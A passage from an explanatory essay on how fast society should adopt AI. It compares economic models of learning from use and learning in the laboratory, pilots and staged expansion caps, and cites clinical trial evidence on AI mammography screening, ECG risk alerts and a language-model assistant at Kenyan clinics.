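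The answer changes if society cannot undo adoption. The value of adopting a share *x* is then:

*x*(*b* − μ*d*) + β[(1 − μ)*b* − μ(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*) − μ*x*²(*d* − *b*)]

The first part is the first period. In the brackets, a sound tool spreads everywhere, a fault that nobody noticed also spreads everywhere, and a fault that somebody noticed stays where it already is. This expression is highest when:

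*x* = [*b* − μ*d* + βμ(*d* − *b*)] / [2βμ(*d* − *b*)]

For the medication tool, that is (4 + 5) / 10, so the health service should start with 90% of its hospitals. Doubling the second period's stakes has the same effect as doubling its weight, which lowers the starting share to (4 + 10) / 20, or 70%. Although Gans wrote the paper as a reply to calls for delay, a slower start is also better in his model when stakes grow and nobody can undo the adoption.

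Gans compares learning from use with what he calls lab learning, where the chance of finding the harm doesn't depend on how widely people use AI. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with having no way to learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without further information, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How society learns | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
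|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two papers therefore disagree less about the speed of adoption than their conclusions suggest. They mainly differ over where knowledge of a tool's faults comes from, which depends on the fault. Laboratory tests can show whether a tool confuses two drug names, but they are much less likely to show whether tired staff stop checking its answers. Gans warns that such tests can miss how people change their behaviour in response to AI.

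### How much a pilot can reveal

The example's pilot looks almost as good as waiting for a test because it always reveals the fault. Under Gans's assumption, a pilot at a tenth of the hospitals would reveal it only one time in ten, which lowers the pilot's value from 8.9 to 4.85. The first period still yields 0.4 and a sound tool still yields 9. But a 9% chance that the tool is faulty and nobody notices subtracts 0.09 × 50 = 4.5, and a 1% chance that the pilot hospitals know about the fault and cannot stop subtracts 0.01 × 5 = 0.05.

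This assumption undervalues pilots. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary for a general audience, Gans himself recommends small experiments to find harms early enough to limit the damage. A small experiment is more likely to reveal a common harm than a rare one. In a pilot of 5,000 patients, a fault that harms one patient in 1,000 has a more than 99% chance of harming at least one of them. For a fault that harms one in 20,000, the chance is only 22%. Staff also have to recognise the harm when it happens.

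If the chance of revealing the fault is *p*, the pilot is worth 4.4 + 4.5*p*. Full adoption without a way to stop is worth 8, so the pilot is better only if *p* is above 80%. When the second period's stakes double, the pilot is worth 8.4 + 9*p* and full adoption is worth 12, so *p* only has to be above 40%. Rapid progress therefore makes a pilot worth running even if it is fairly unreliable at revealing the fault.

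A pilot is useful only if its results can change a decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company choosing between deploying AI, piloting it and waiting. It draws on earlier work that sets three conditions for treating a project as an option: a real right to go ahead later, a limit on losses, and a genuine decision to make when the time comes. A hospital that has already signed a five-year contract for an AI tool doesn't meet the last condition, even if it calls the first year a pilot.

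*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model of a company that decides how far to expand a technology, cannot undo the expansion, and may care too little about harm to others. The paper recommends a cap on how much the company can expand in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence arrives. For example, a health service might allow the medication tool in ten hospitals for six months, then in thirty if the results are good. This resembles widening an AI agent's permissions in stages, but the cap limits how many places use the tool.

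The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. It doesn't need to know what else the company may know. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it keeps the chance to react to bad news, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never makes society worse off on average than the regulator's own plan. Their cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case, and the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), arrived at a fixed tax and a strict quota on experiments when learning came only from use.

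The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how widely companies use the technology and knows how society values the good and bad outcomes. Regulators would therefore need registers of which operators use which models before they could enforce such a cap.

### What delay costs in health care

In the example, delay means losing the 4 from the first period. Trials can help estimate the real figure for a particular tool, and breast cancer screening has some of the best evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked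 suspicious areas.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The detection rates in the table come from a European expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If those rates apply elsewhere, a country that screens a million women a year would miss about 1,400 cancers at screening for each year it delayed adopting AI.

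These 1,400 cancers would not all lead to deaths, because doctors would find many of them later and some might never have caused illness. The panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit from finding them early. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of harm, because screening missed them or they grew quickly. There were 12% fewer of these with AI, but the margin of error runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore shows that AI was acceptably close to the standard method or better, but does not prove that it prevented any of these cancers.

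The trial also shows how long good evidence can take to produce. The first women enrolled in April 2021, and these results appeared in January 2026. An image-reading system may stay useful for that long, but a supplier of general-purpose models would have replaced its model many times.

A trial of an AI system that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) gives a more direct estimate of the harm from delay. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the randomised trial of 15,965 patients, in which the system warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients whose doctors received these warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. If a hospital group with 10,000 similar patients a year got the same result, each year of delay would lead to about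 70 more deaths. Of the review's randomised trials designed mainly to test for an effect on deaths, only this one found a benefit, so it is weak evidence of how much harm delay usually causes.

The evidence for language models is weaker. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied an assistant that checks clinicians' notes at 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinicians to have the assistant and 51 to work without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After they adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, they estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant, but chance could explain the difference. The assistant cost about four cents per patient and improved clinicians' notes and treatment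 plans.

An earlier study of the same assistant, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more promising results. It found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits, but it did not assign individual patients or clinicians at random, and some of its authors worked for OpenAI. A government that used those figures to estimate the harm from delaying adoption would have expected a clear benefit to patients, which the later trial did not find. The later trial ran from April to July 2025, so a current model might do better, but testing this would require a new trial.

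The Kenyan clinics also show that some harms appear only when a model is in use. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. They found harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of these the advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the assistant fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes. Testing the model alone might have revealed the harmful advice, but not that clinicians would accept more than half of it.

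### What the models leave out

Neither of the two main models includes competition between countries. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post, replied to Acemoglu and Lensman that competition from other countries strengthens the case for adopting quickly. This is a serious concern for banks, whose customers can move to foreign rivals, but hardly for a waterworks. Other countries' experience can also be a reason to wait. If a hospital abroad discovers the fault in the medication tool, waiting is worth 9 instead of 4, and the health service has risked nothing. But no country learns anything if each waits for another to go first, and Gans notes that countries tend to produce too little of such knowledge because others share the benefit.

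Attackers are a stronger reason to hurry. The example values a period of waiting at zero, but criminals with new AI tools may attack a hospital while it keeps its old methods. Suppose the tool the hospital is considering would prevent these attacks, and going without it would mean a loss of 3 in the first period. Waiting for a test is then worth 9 − 3 = 6, which is less than the 8 from adopting without a way to stop. With the original stakes, adoption is the better choice if the loss is above 1. Once the second period's stakes double, the loss has to be above 6. A limit on how fast services adopt AI may therefore need an exception for defensive tools.

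Harm can also reach people whose services never adopted AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage falls only on the sectors that use the technology, but a failure on the electricity grid can stop a waterworks that uses no AI. The grid operator will probably consider only its own losses when adopting AI, so a regulator has more reason to slow adoption on the grid than in a service whose failures don't disrupt others.

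Finally, both models add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The medication tool's average of 4 could come from a 10% chance that every region loses 50, or from a tool that gives nine regions 10 each while the tenth loses 50 every time, perhaps because many patients there speak a language the tool handles badly. The second tool would be unfair to people who had no say in the choice. Even the Swedish trial cannot rule out this kind of unfairness, because it included no data on race or ethnicity, according to a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). A regulator that lets a tool spread in stages could require results for each group of patients before it allows the next stage.
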